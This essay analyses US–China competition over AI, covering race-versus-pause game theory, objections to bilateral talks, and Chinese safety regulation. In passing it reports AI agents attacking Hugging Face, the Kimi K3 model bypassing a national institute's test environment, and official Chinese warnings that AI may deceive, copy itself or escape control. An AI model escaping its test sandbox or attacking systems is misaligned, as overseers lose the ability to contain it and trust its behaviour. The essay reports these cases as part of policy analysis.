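Roussel and colleagues vary the severity of a catastrophe in this way. In their model, two states either pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the outcome depends on how bad the states consider a disaster relative to how good victory would be. The formulas imply that both states race if this ratio is below about 1.6, and that each pauses whatever the other does if it is above roughly nine. Between those values, they are in a stag hunt. If one state is well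 ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues also believe that fear of disaster is rising, which would make a pause more likely. But much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including the Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

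*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion, that greater danger does not deter racing and even widens the range of conditions in which rational developers would release a system at an expected loss. In the worked example, suppose that a single racer creates all the danger, so that p and q are equal. A country whose rival is racing then gets twice as much by racing as by holding back, however likely catastrophe is, although mutual restraint can still be stable. Much therefore depends on how much safer the world becomes when only one country slows down, which is unknown.

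### Can the rivals know too much about each other?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to doubt that the two countries should build trust by showing each other how far they have got. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

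A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race is decided by skill rather than by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The answer depends on what the teams know:

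- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = µ/(en). A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at this level of s.
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). Weak teams therefore take the most risk.
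- If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins, with s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team, and this is at least as good as long as s is no higher than Δ/e.

In each case a result above 1 means complete safety. Under the last formula, knowledge can be dangerous because when both leading teams can see that they are almost level, Δ is close to 0 and so is the winner's safety.

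For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Formula | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 2, e = 0.5 | µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(2e), or 0 if µ ≥ 2e | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 1 − 2µ/(3(e + 1)), or (e + 1)²/(3µ²) if µ ≥ e + 1 | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 1 − µ/(3e), plus (µ − e)³/(3eµ²) if µ ≥ e | 42% | 23% | 67% |

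In every column, the race is safest when the rivals know neither side's capability. Knowing both capabilities is usually more dangerous than each rival knowing only its own, but it is safer in the last column, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters more than skill. The first two columns show that the race is safer when there is less enmity.

The United States and China cannot avoid learning about the gap between their AI capabilities, because anyone can test the models each country releases and both governments can read published estimates. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but have more reason to take risks when they discover they are close.

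The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two competitors change speed at any time, and openness then looks much better. Safety advances at a fixed rate in their model, and the danger begins when the leading AI gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are stable, and at high levels only the safe pace is. Faster progress on safety also makes the safe pace easier to sustain. The model is about profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might apply to the United States and China.

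Cheating is less tempting in this model because the other side can respond by racing. Secrecy weakens that threat because a competitor that hides its new AI models until release can build a lead before anyone reacts, and the longer the delay, the bigger the lead. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same economists found that when the danger is high, each firm would stop if and only if its rival did. If the firms cannot observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will give up first.

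These findings are compatible with the older model. Knowing that a rival is close behind increases the temptation to cut corners when nothing restrains either side, but it helps both sides detect cheating once they have agreed to hold back. This suggests that rivals should open up about capabilities as part of an agreement rather than well before one. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also hinder the trust that an agreement needs. This argument against openness about capabilities hardly applies to safety methods, which a country can share without showing how advanced its best models are.

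### More than two players, with different fears

Two-player models leave out most of the people who make the decisions. Companies build nearly all frontier models, and they compete with firms at home and abroad. A deal between Washington and Beijing would achieve little unless each government could make its own companies comply. More competitors also tend to increase the danger. With µ at 2, e at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives no risk of disaster for two teams but a 60% risk for five. Politicians have domestic rivals too, and Roussel and colleagues note that a party facing an election may make choices that harm the country in the long run.

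The worked example also assumes that both governments agree on how great the danger is. If Washington believes the lower figures and Beijing the higher ones, Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but it races too because it expects Washington to.

Xi and Trump sound far apart in public, but public remarks are poor evidence of what a government believes. Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, while Trump wrote in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that is behind in AI has a reason to sound worried, since a slowdown by the country ahead would help it catch up.

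Being behind may also make a country more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simulated race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A government with advisers and months to think may behave differently from someone playing a game. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) are more optimistic in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which finds that, in theory, a laggard does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader, provided that the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. China is less than a year behind, so the second condition is doubtful, and the next crisis over Taiwan could raise hostility too far for the first to hold.

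### Is there a race at all?

Many American politicians assume that the United States is in a race with China over AI. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that the United States "will lose the race to China" if it rushes AI rules into law. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

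Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to reach superintelligence first. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think Beijing does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it were in such a race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and writes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have their own reasons to want less regulation. Washington has not consistently acted as though it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

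There is also some evidence that China is racing toward superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is one company's plan rather than national policy, but company plans also account for much of the American side of the supposed race. The lack of official Chinese talk about superintelligence proves little, because a government that was racing might keep quiet about it.

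The public evidence better fits a more ordinary rivalry, in which the two countries compete hard over chips, customers and military uses while some of their companies pursue superintelligence. That could change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race too. In a stag hunt, even a mistaken belief can have this effect. If Washington wrongly concluded that China was racing, it would race too, and Beijing would then have good reason to do the same.

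## What are the objections to talks, and how are they answered?

Some people accept that the two countries share a danger but still oppose negotiating over it. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Semafor collected senators' views on the planned AI talks and found that they did not divide neatly by party. A Republican and a Democrat were open to the talks, while another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, was "very wary".

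Critics often conflate talks, which let officials compare notes or warn each other of accidents, with binding limits, which would oblige each country to give something up. Many of the best-known critics oppose only binding limits, or only some of those limits. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he praises the incident channel and wants Washington to pursue coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

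### Would Beijing keep a promise?

Blumenthal told Semafor he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner". The closest thing to a test of this is a 2015 agreement on hacking.

For years, American companies had complained that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers, and by summer 2015 the Obama administration was openly considering sanctions. On 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, he and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The deal did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armed forces. The two sides also set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime, with a hotline.

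At first the deal seemed to work. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye attributed it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. FireEye could count only the break-ins it discovered, so part of the fall may have come from hackers hiding better.

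By 2018 American officials were saying the theft had resumed. The US Trade Representative accused the Chinese government of supporting intrusions into American companies, and in November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two hackers, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, over a campaign that had hit more than 45 technology companies and had continued through the years when the theft had supposedly subsided. Beijing denied the charges.

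People who distrust China cite how the promise ended, while people who favour agreements cite its first two years. Most likely, the promise reduced theft for a while, mainly because Washington had shown that it would punish a breach, and its effect faded as relations worsened. This offers some support for agreements backed by a credible penalty, but very little for those that rest on goodwill.

A promise to limit AI development would be harder to police than the 2015 one. A hacker leaves traces on the victim's computers, but a laboratory in Hangzhou that secretly trained a forbidden model would leave none in the United States. So the record is a good argument against any binding limit that nobody can check, but a much weaker one against an incident channel. If Beijing kept quiet about an accident, Washington would know about as much as it would have without the channel.

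Beijing can raise the same objection. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran even though international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

### What could leak?

Blumenthal also saw a "likelihood" that a dialogue would involve theft of intellectual property. The worry is reasonable for meetings between engineers. A specialist who explains how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has to describe roughly what useful help would look like. Some safety methods also make models more capable or easier to sell. Researchers developed training on people's ratings of a model's answers partly to make AI safer, and it became one of the main methods for building commercial chatbots.

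Diplomats have much less technical knowledge to give away, and the losses that American companies complain about have come by other routes. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed in February that Chinese firms had harvested its models' answers in about 16 million exchanges, some 13 million of them by MiniMax. A campaign by Alibaba that surfaced in September involved 151 million exchanges. Grey-market resellers also sell access to Anthropic's models through proxies abroad, and some of them sell their customers' conversations as training data. None of this depended on a dialogue between governments, so cancelling the dialogue wouldn't stop it.

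Talks also don't oblige either side to share its technology. Semafor mentions a New York Times report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking skills.

Some former officials answer that the United States has more to learn from talks than to lose. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports on an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026, where former American officials who had worked on China defended even dialogue for its own sake. One was Jeannette Chu, who worked to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands as the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She called talks "how we get visibility into where China is going" and a matter of American self-preservation. Without them, she argued, Washington would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities,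 let alone exploit them.

One problem with this hard-headed argument is that Chinese officials can also read it in the South China Morning Post. If they conclude that the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, they will say as little as possible. They will also look for American weaknesses, but the exchange probably favours the United States. American laboratories publish long reports on their models' dangers and some of their accidents, and Congress holds open hearings, so Chinese officials can already learn a great deal without talks. American officials have fewer such sources on China.

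### Is the American lead a safety asset?

Amodei has made the fullest case that the US lead over China itself protects people, and he is also a leading advocate of slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause made little sense when first proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that researchers can learn much from today's models. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time well.

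But according to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they delayed longer, the Chinese projects could pull ahead and would then run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Amodei also fears that, even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

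On this argument, a lead gives the United States time to work on safety, so it makes sense to extend the lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists the measures Amodei asked for, which include refusing to sell China advanced chips, cracking down on smuggling and stopping unauthorised distillation. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said at a forum in September, "You cannot do safety from second place." Chinese rivals threaten Anthropic's market share, so the company would benefit commercially from these measures, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

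Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months, measured from public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American laboratories tend to keep their best models in-house for longer than Chinese ones do. If the lead is nine months and China carries on at full speed, the United States could stop for nine months, or run at half speed for 18, before China drew level. Either way, the delay is nine months, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Any longer delay would require a bigger lead or a slowdown by China as well, so his own argument is a reason for Washington to talk to Beijing.

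However, China might not carry on at full speed if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save effort. They train on American models' answers (a practice called distillation), buy datasets months later at a fraction of the price, and copy methods that American researchers have already shown to work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the American advantage in compute alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. If that is right, and American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might barely change.

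ChinaTalk looks at two ways of slowing down:

- Governments could restrict what goes into new models, by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. This would cost the United States a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gave up a large share of its compute would lose less ground than one might expect.
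- Laboratories could keep building at full speed but test models for longer before release. This would probably preserve the real gap and might even widen it.

These estimates are rough because they rest on the few cases in which anyone can tell how much distillation helped. They seem least reliable for software agents, where China is closest to the United States and seems to have borrowed most. A company can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still see the code it writes and the actions it takes. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If such defences hold up, which Anthropic itself doubts, the American lead should grow. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American laboratories, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

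ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down or regulate AI development with less danger to its lead than many people think. This weakens the objection to restraint, but also one argument for talks, because it means Washington could do a good deal without an agreement.

Some of those who most want to preserve the American lead also make it sound fairly secure. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee in June that compute was likely to decide the competition and that China's best chips were falling further behind America's. If he is right, the United States has more time than the benchmark gap suggests.

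Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that the lead means as much as Amodei thinks. A country can be ahead in solving mathematics problems and behind in robots, factories or drones, and a better model does not bring military domination until somebody has found the minerals, built the factories and trained the units. He also points out that Amodei fears AI will escape its makers' control, yet assumes that AI in China will do what the Chinese government wants. The agents that attacked Hugging Face over the summer belonged to a leading American laboratory, which strengthens this point. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) adds that Sam Altman sees two major risks, a loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person or company. An American lead would not by itself prevent either.

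Keeping the largest possible lead also conflicts with getting an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the view that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be ready to use a threat, which they call "throttling", to encourage a mutual deal. China can also apply pressure, by restricting the rare earths that go into American missiles and drones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a model by Roussel and colleagues in which a country that is behind may sprint while the leader pauses. In that model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the sprint, not a shortage of chips. By the newspaper's count, Amodei's September essay gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

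His language may also discourage talks. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci argues that it is unrealistic to call a country a "grave danger" and expect it to negotiate. Falcucci cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but admits that the study was not about political leaders.

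The US lead matters a great deal when deciding whether to accept a limit on the speed of AI development, but it has almost no bearing on whether to set up a hotline. Amodei's own list of possible deals with China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, and the lowest would not reduce the US lead at all.

### Can talks without enforcement do harm?

Before the September summit, senior American officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement with China. An unenforceable agreement might merely be useless, but it could also make things worse. It might reassure Congress and the public, who would then put off real precautions. Or it might buy time for the side that is behind, if Washington held back new export controls to keep the talks alive.

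Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took part in the Geneva talks of 2024. He told the Los Angeles Times that the Party would certainly dislike an AI that undermined its rule, but that it was "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing sees this as an international problem that needs a negotiated solution, particularly while it believes it is at a disadvantage. He did not object to talks as such, and thought the Trump administration was "rightfully cautious" in its readiness to engage.

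Enforcement is hardest for the most ambitious proposals. Amodei compares a possible "speed limit" on AI that improves itself to SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure from outside how fast an AI is improving itself. From above, a data centre training a dangerous successor looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors or special hardware might change this, but neither is in place. A limit that one side obeyed and the other secretly ignored would be worse than no limit.

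If Beijing hoped to use the existing talks to hold off new export controls, it had little success. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Washington has been softer elsewhere. NDTV reported in September that the administration had avoided harsher measures against chip smuggling in South-East Asia and had not sanctioned Chinese companies for distillation. But NDTV attributed this caution to the risk to rare earth supplies, which has nothing to do with AI safety. Because the same officials now handle trade and AI, it may become harder to tell which of the two Washington is protecting when it holds back.

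An incident channel could create false comfort, which is hard to detect, if American officials began to treat silence from Beijing as a sign that nothing had gone wrong. The US can guard against this at little extra cost by continuing to collect intelligence and tighten safeguards at home as though the channel did not exist. Lawmakers could still use talks as an excuse to postpone domestic rules, but they could just as easily use the absence of talks, and several have already argued that America must not regulate while China races ahead.

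### Whose rules?

The last objection is about status and influence. Around the time of Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on AI at the Capitol in April 2026, Bessent wrote that the danger to AI safety lay in "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. In a paper on how the competition might look in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have to lead in AI to shape its rules and norms. *From Burlington to Beijing*, on the conservative blog Power Line, says that the scariest future for AI would be one shaped by a "totalitarian geopolitical adversary".

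The Washington Post's editorial board also objected to Sanders's approach, under the headline "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". According to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, the editorial noted that the two Chinese academics on his panel had "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". Calling cooperation a fantasy requires evidence that Beijing won't agree to anything useful, while calling it dangerous requires evidence that the attempt would harm the United States, for example by reducing its influence over the rules. Since the editorial appeared, Trump's own government has agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, so cooperation on that modest scale is no longer a fantasy, though it remains unclear whether anything larger is possible.

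The objection has substance. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, which in official use includes the security of the Party's rule. A vague joint promise to make AI "safe" might lend American approval to censorship. A government also gains prestige by helping to write the rules, whatever they contain.

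The best reply is to keep the talks narrow. Beijing and Washington face the same question of whether a model will help someone make nerve gas, and they can compare ways of testing for it without discussing what a chatbot may say about Tiananmen Square. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, one of the two academics, suggested something close to this at the panel. He called existing international efforts, including those at the UN, fragmented and less effective than they should be, and proposed that American, Chinese and other scientists develop safety standards and technical protocols together. His Beijing colleague Zeng Yi wanted concrete, technically feasible steps.

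China also does not depend on American talks for a place in AI diplomacy. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, got its own resolution through the UN General Assembly and has proposed a new world organisation. When the United States stays away, it has less say in what such bodies produce. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, counters that rules tend to follow power, and that the country that leads in AI will set them. Power does matter, but a country can have it without the best technology. Few of the largest internet companies are European, but the European Union's data protection law changed how they handle personal information around the world because they wanted access to the European market. China has a huge market too, and developers abroad already build on its free models. Both will spread Chinese practices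 whether or not the United States takes part in talks.

Bessent's role in the talks is the best evidence that this objection doesn't rule them out. In May he told CNBC that the discussions with China would be about "best practices" for keeping advanced models away from non-state groups, and he has led them since.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are about facts that someone could at least partly check. If ChinaTalk's account of the lead is right, Chinese progress should slow some months after American laboratories start to hold models back for longer. If Chinese models kept improving at the old rate, Amodei's fear of losing the lead would look much better founded. The dates of export controls, sanctions and safety laws, along with what officials say about their timing, can show whether talks delay American action. Whether China keeps its word depends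 on the promise, and the 2015 agreement shows that outsiders can sometimes measure compliance but may still argue about the cause. Intelligence agencies can investigate what has leaked, but the public will rarely see the results.

The dispute over standing is mostly about values. Two people could agree on everything the talks achieved and still disagree about whether it is wrong in itself to treat an authoritarian government as a partner in writing rules for AI.

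How much evidence a government needs also depends on its values. As the worked example of the race showed, the worse a government considers its rival's victory, the more confidence it needs in the rival's restraint. A better record of Chinese compliance might make American officials more confident, but they could not use it to judge how bad a world led by Beijing would be.

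## What does Beijing want, and what does it fear?

China's leaders want China to catch up with the United States in AI and to use it throughout the economy. They also fear what AI could do to the country, but their fears only partly match those of the American researchers who want a slowdown. Some Chinese officials have warned that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity. Others worry more about foreign spies, hackers and propagandists who might use AI against the Communist Party.

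### Official warnings

The most explicit warnings about loss of control are in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee and computer emergency centre first released in September 2024. The first version said it could not rule out future AI obtaining resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control, according to NDTV's *Explained*, a Reuters report. Framework 2.0, from September 2025, added that this might follow a sudden and unexpected leap in the AI's intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website later said this principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. In the 2026 update, released on 14 September, the regulator added that AI was increasingly capable of deception, according to Mint's *China also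 thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

The Framework is only guidance, however, and loss of control is one item on a long list that includes weapons of mass destruction and the misuse of open-source models.

In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that China needed technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans for AI. In June 2026 he warned of a "loss of control". In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he called for safeguards against autonomous systems that might evade human oversight, and asked other countries to set up early-warning and emergency mechanisms too. Meta.mk's *Си ја гледа Кина како лидер на новиот глобален поредок* (2026), a report in Macedonian, calls the speech's remarks on AI safety his clearest up to then. He also said in the speech that AI should "always remain under human control", and told Trump almost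 exactly the same thing in Shenzhen four months later.

But much of the July speech was about access to AI. Xi promoted open-source models, promised to help developing countries build their own AI capacity and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" (Ma, 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*). Right after the line about human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a veiled reference to American chip restrictions.

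The state security minister, Chen Yixin, published the most detailed account of Beijing's fears on 13 September 2026, in a magazine run by the internet regulator. The Los Angeles Times summarised it as a warning that runaway AI could threaten Party control. However, none of the six risks in Chen's article, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) sets out in Chinese, is an AI escaping human control:

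- Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and undermine the Party's rule.
- AI makes hacking cheaper and faster. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- Foreign intelligence agencies could collect more secrets, partly because Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign chatbots.
- Countries that lead in AI could use national security as a pretext for holding others back.
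- AI could disrupt government and public order, for example through opaque algorithms or automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible.
- AI is changing warfare, and whoever has the better algorithms will gain the initiative on the battlefield.

According to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), Chen sees the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. In the first three risks, the danger comes mainly from people using AI. The fifth comes closest to loss of control, but it concerns bad administration rather than an AI with aims of its own.

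Chen's remedies follow from this. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* lists stronger Party leadership, a platform for monitoring AI security, regular guidance for companies and more research on Chinese chips. He also called for deeper international cooperation. None of these measures would slow AI development. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, Chen describes innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement".

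### What Chinese developers have to do

China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States does at the federal level. Since August 2023, companies have had to register any generative AI model capable of influencing public opinion and pass a security assessment before releasing it to the public. The model must uphold "core socialist values", but it must also avoid discrimination, respect people's rights and be reasonably reliable. A national standard from April 2025 turned these aims into tests covering 31 kinds of risk, and guidelines issued that September set out how companies should prepare for and respond to security incidents.

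*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) found that these rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. The 31 risks fall under content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A company could therefore satisfy the regulator about what its chatbot says on Chinese politics without anyone checking whether the chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen.

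Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers adopt frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer says in advance how it will test for dangerous abilities, what result would count as too dangerous, and what it will do if a model reaches that point. For example, it might promise not to publish a model's weights if tests show that the model gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Such a promise would matter particularly in China, where most leading models are open-weight.

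Such a requirement could build on China's emergency law, which already divides disaster response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. A frontier safety policy would fit into the first two stages. In February 2025 the government also put AI security incidents on a list of dangers to monitor, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. They may be right, but the list is weak evidence by itself, because "artificial intelligence security" could also refer to data leaks or routine hacking.

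The United States has no comprehensive federal law of this kind either. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, voluntarily pledged to assess their models' safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards. An update in July 2025 extended the pledge to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. That month Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI published a template policy for the industry. It covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control, and sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can halt a model's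 release or further development.

Companies publish so little that it is hard to know how far they keep these promises. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but has not disclosed the results. A government-affiliated institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, tested 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen family in 2025 and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often an amateur could get complete attack code out of a model. Even so, outsiders have learned much of what they know about the strongest Chinese models from British and American testers. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute over the summer, according to NDTV.

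### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

When Amodei called for an American slowdown in September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused the United States of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", the Los Angeles Times reported. Beijing might have been expected to welcome a slowdown, since China is behind. The state newspaper Global Times had already called Amodei's essay a "Cold War manual". Its editorial, as quoted in Portuguese in Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026), said that the real aim was to contain Chinese AI with technological barriers and regulatory monopolies.

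The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wanted to pair the slowdown with tighter chip controls to preserve the democracies' lead. But he runs a private company and doesn't make American policy, and Trump rejected a slowdown as firmly as Beijing did.

Another reason is that people in the Chinese industry tend to think the danger is far away. Some engineers at leading laboratories told Mint's reporters that they were still months or more behind the Americans and that an existential threat seemed remote. In the same article, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that Americans "may see more dangerous things" because their models are more advanced. She added that Chinese researchers lack the same culture of studying AI's effects on society. If she is right, Chinese laboratories may worry more as their models improve, though they will also have more to lose from stopping by then.

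The government also expects a great deal from AI. In January 2026 Xi called the technology an "epoch-making technological transformation" and asked for a "whole-of-nation" effort to remove bottlenecks in Chinese technology, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). The "AI Plus" programme, which Cowhig describes, is meant to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government.

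Chinese diplomats use this emphasis on everyday applications to argue that the United States is responsible for the most dangerous advances. If Beijing wanted only applications, it would lose fairly little from a cap on the most powerful models that applied equally to both countries. But Chinese officials have shown no public interest in such a cap. They may expect Washington to write the terms in its own favour, or they may want the most powerful models too. American officials cite Chinese attempts to copy or steal the best American models as evidence that Beijing does want them.

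### The United Nations and a new world body

Beijing prefers to discuss AI rules at the UN, and in July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the fullest case for this approach, calling for a global system centred on the UN.

Everyone in the group that wrote the report came from a Chinese institution or from the World Internet Conference itself. The conference, now formally an international organisation based in Beijing, grew out of an annual event in Wuzhen that China's internet regulator helped to run. The title page makes the report look very international. Zeng Yi, the Beijing scientist who later spoke at Sanders's panel, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University co-led the project. The contributors included the British computer scientist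 Wendy Hall and academics from Germany, Brazil and Russia, alongside staff of Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese state broadcaster and government research bodies.

The report is therefore evidence of what well-connected Chinese scientists and institutions are willing to endorse publicly. It is not a statement of Chinese government policy, and still less a consensus of the world's experts. These scientists and institutions take loss of control seriously, and their main political positions match the government's. For example, they criticise countries that seek an advantage through "export controls and technological blockades", and argue that such measures have failed to stop AI from spreading and may damage the countries that impose them.

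They also argue that AI's dangers cross borders so easily that no country can deal with them alone. As evidence that the problem is growing, they cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures probably exaggerate the trend, because they come from a database that draws on news reports, and journalists now write far more about AI.

The UN suits Beijing for political reasons as well. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, and many developing countries care more about getting access to AI than about limiting the strongest models. In July Xi offered training and cooperation centres to the BRICS group of emerging economies, South-East Asia, Latin America and the African Union. This builds support for China but does little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, since most of these countries have no company that can build a frontier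 model. Any limit on such models would depend mainly on Washington and Beijing.

China's offer to share AI may also have limits. Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its leading models.

### Can a country be restricted and courted at once?

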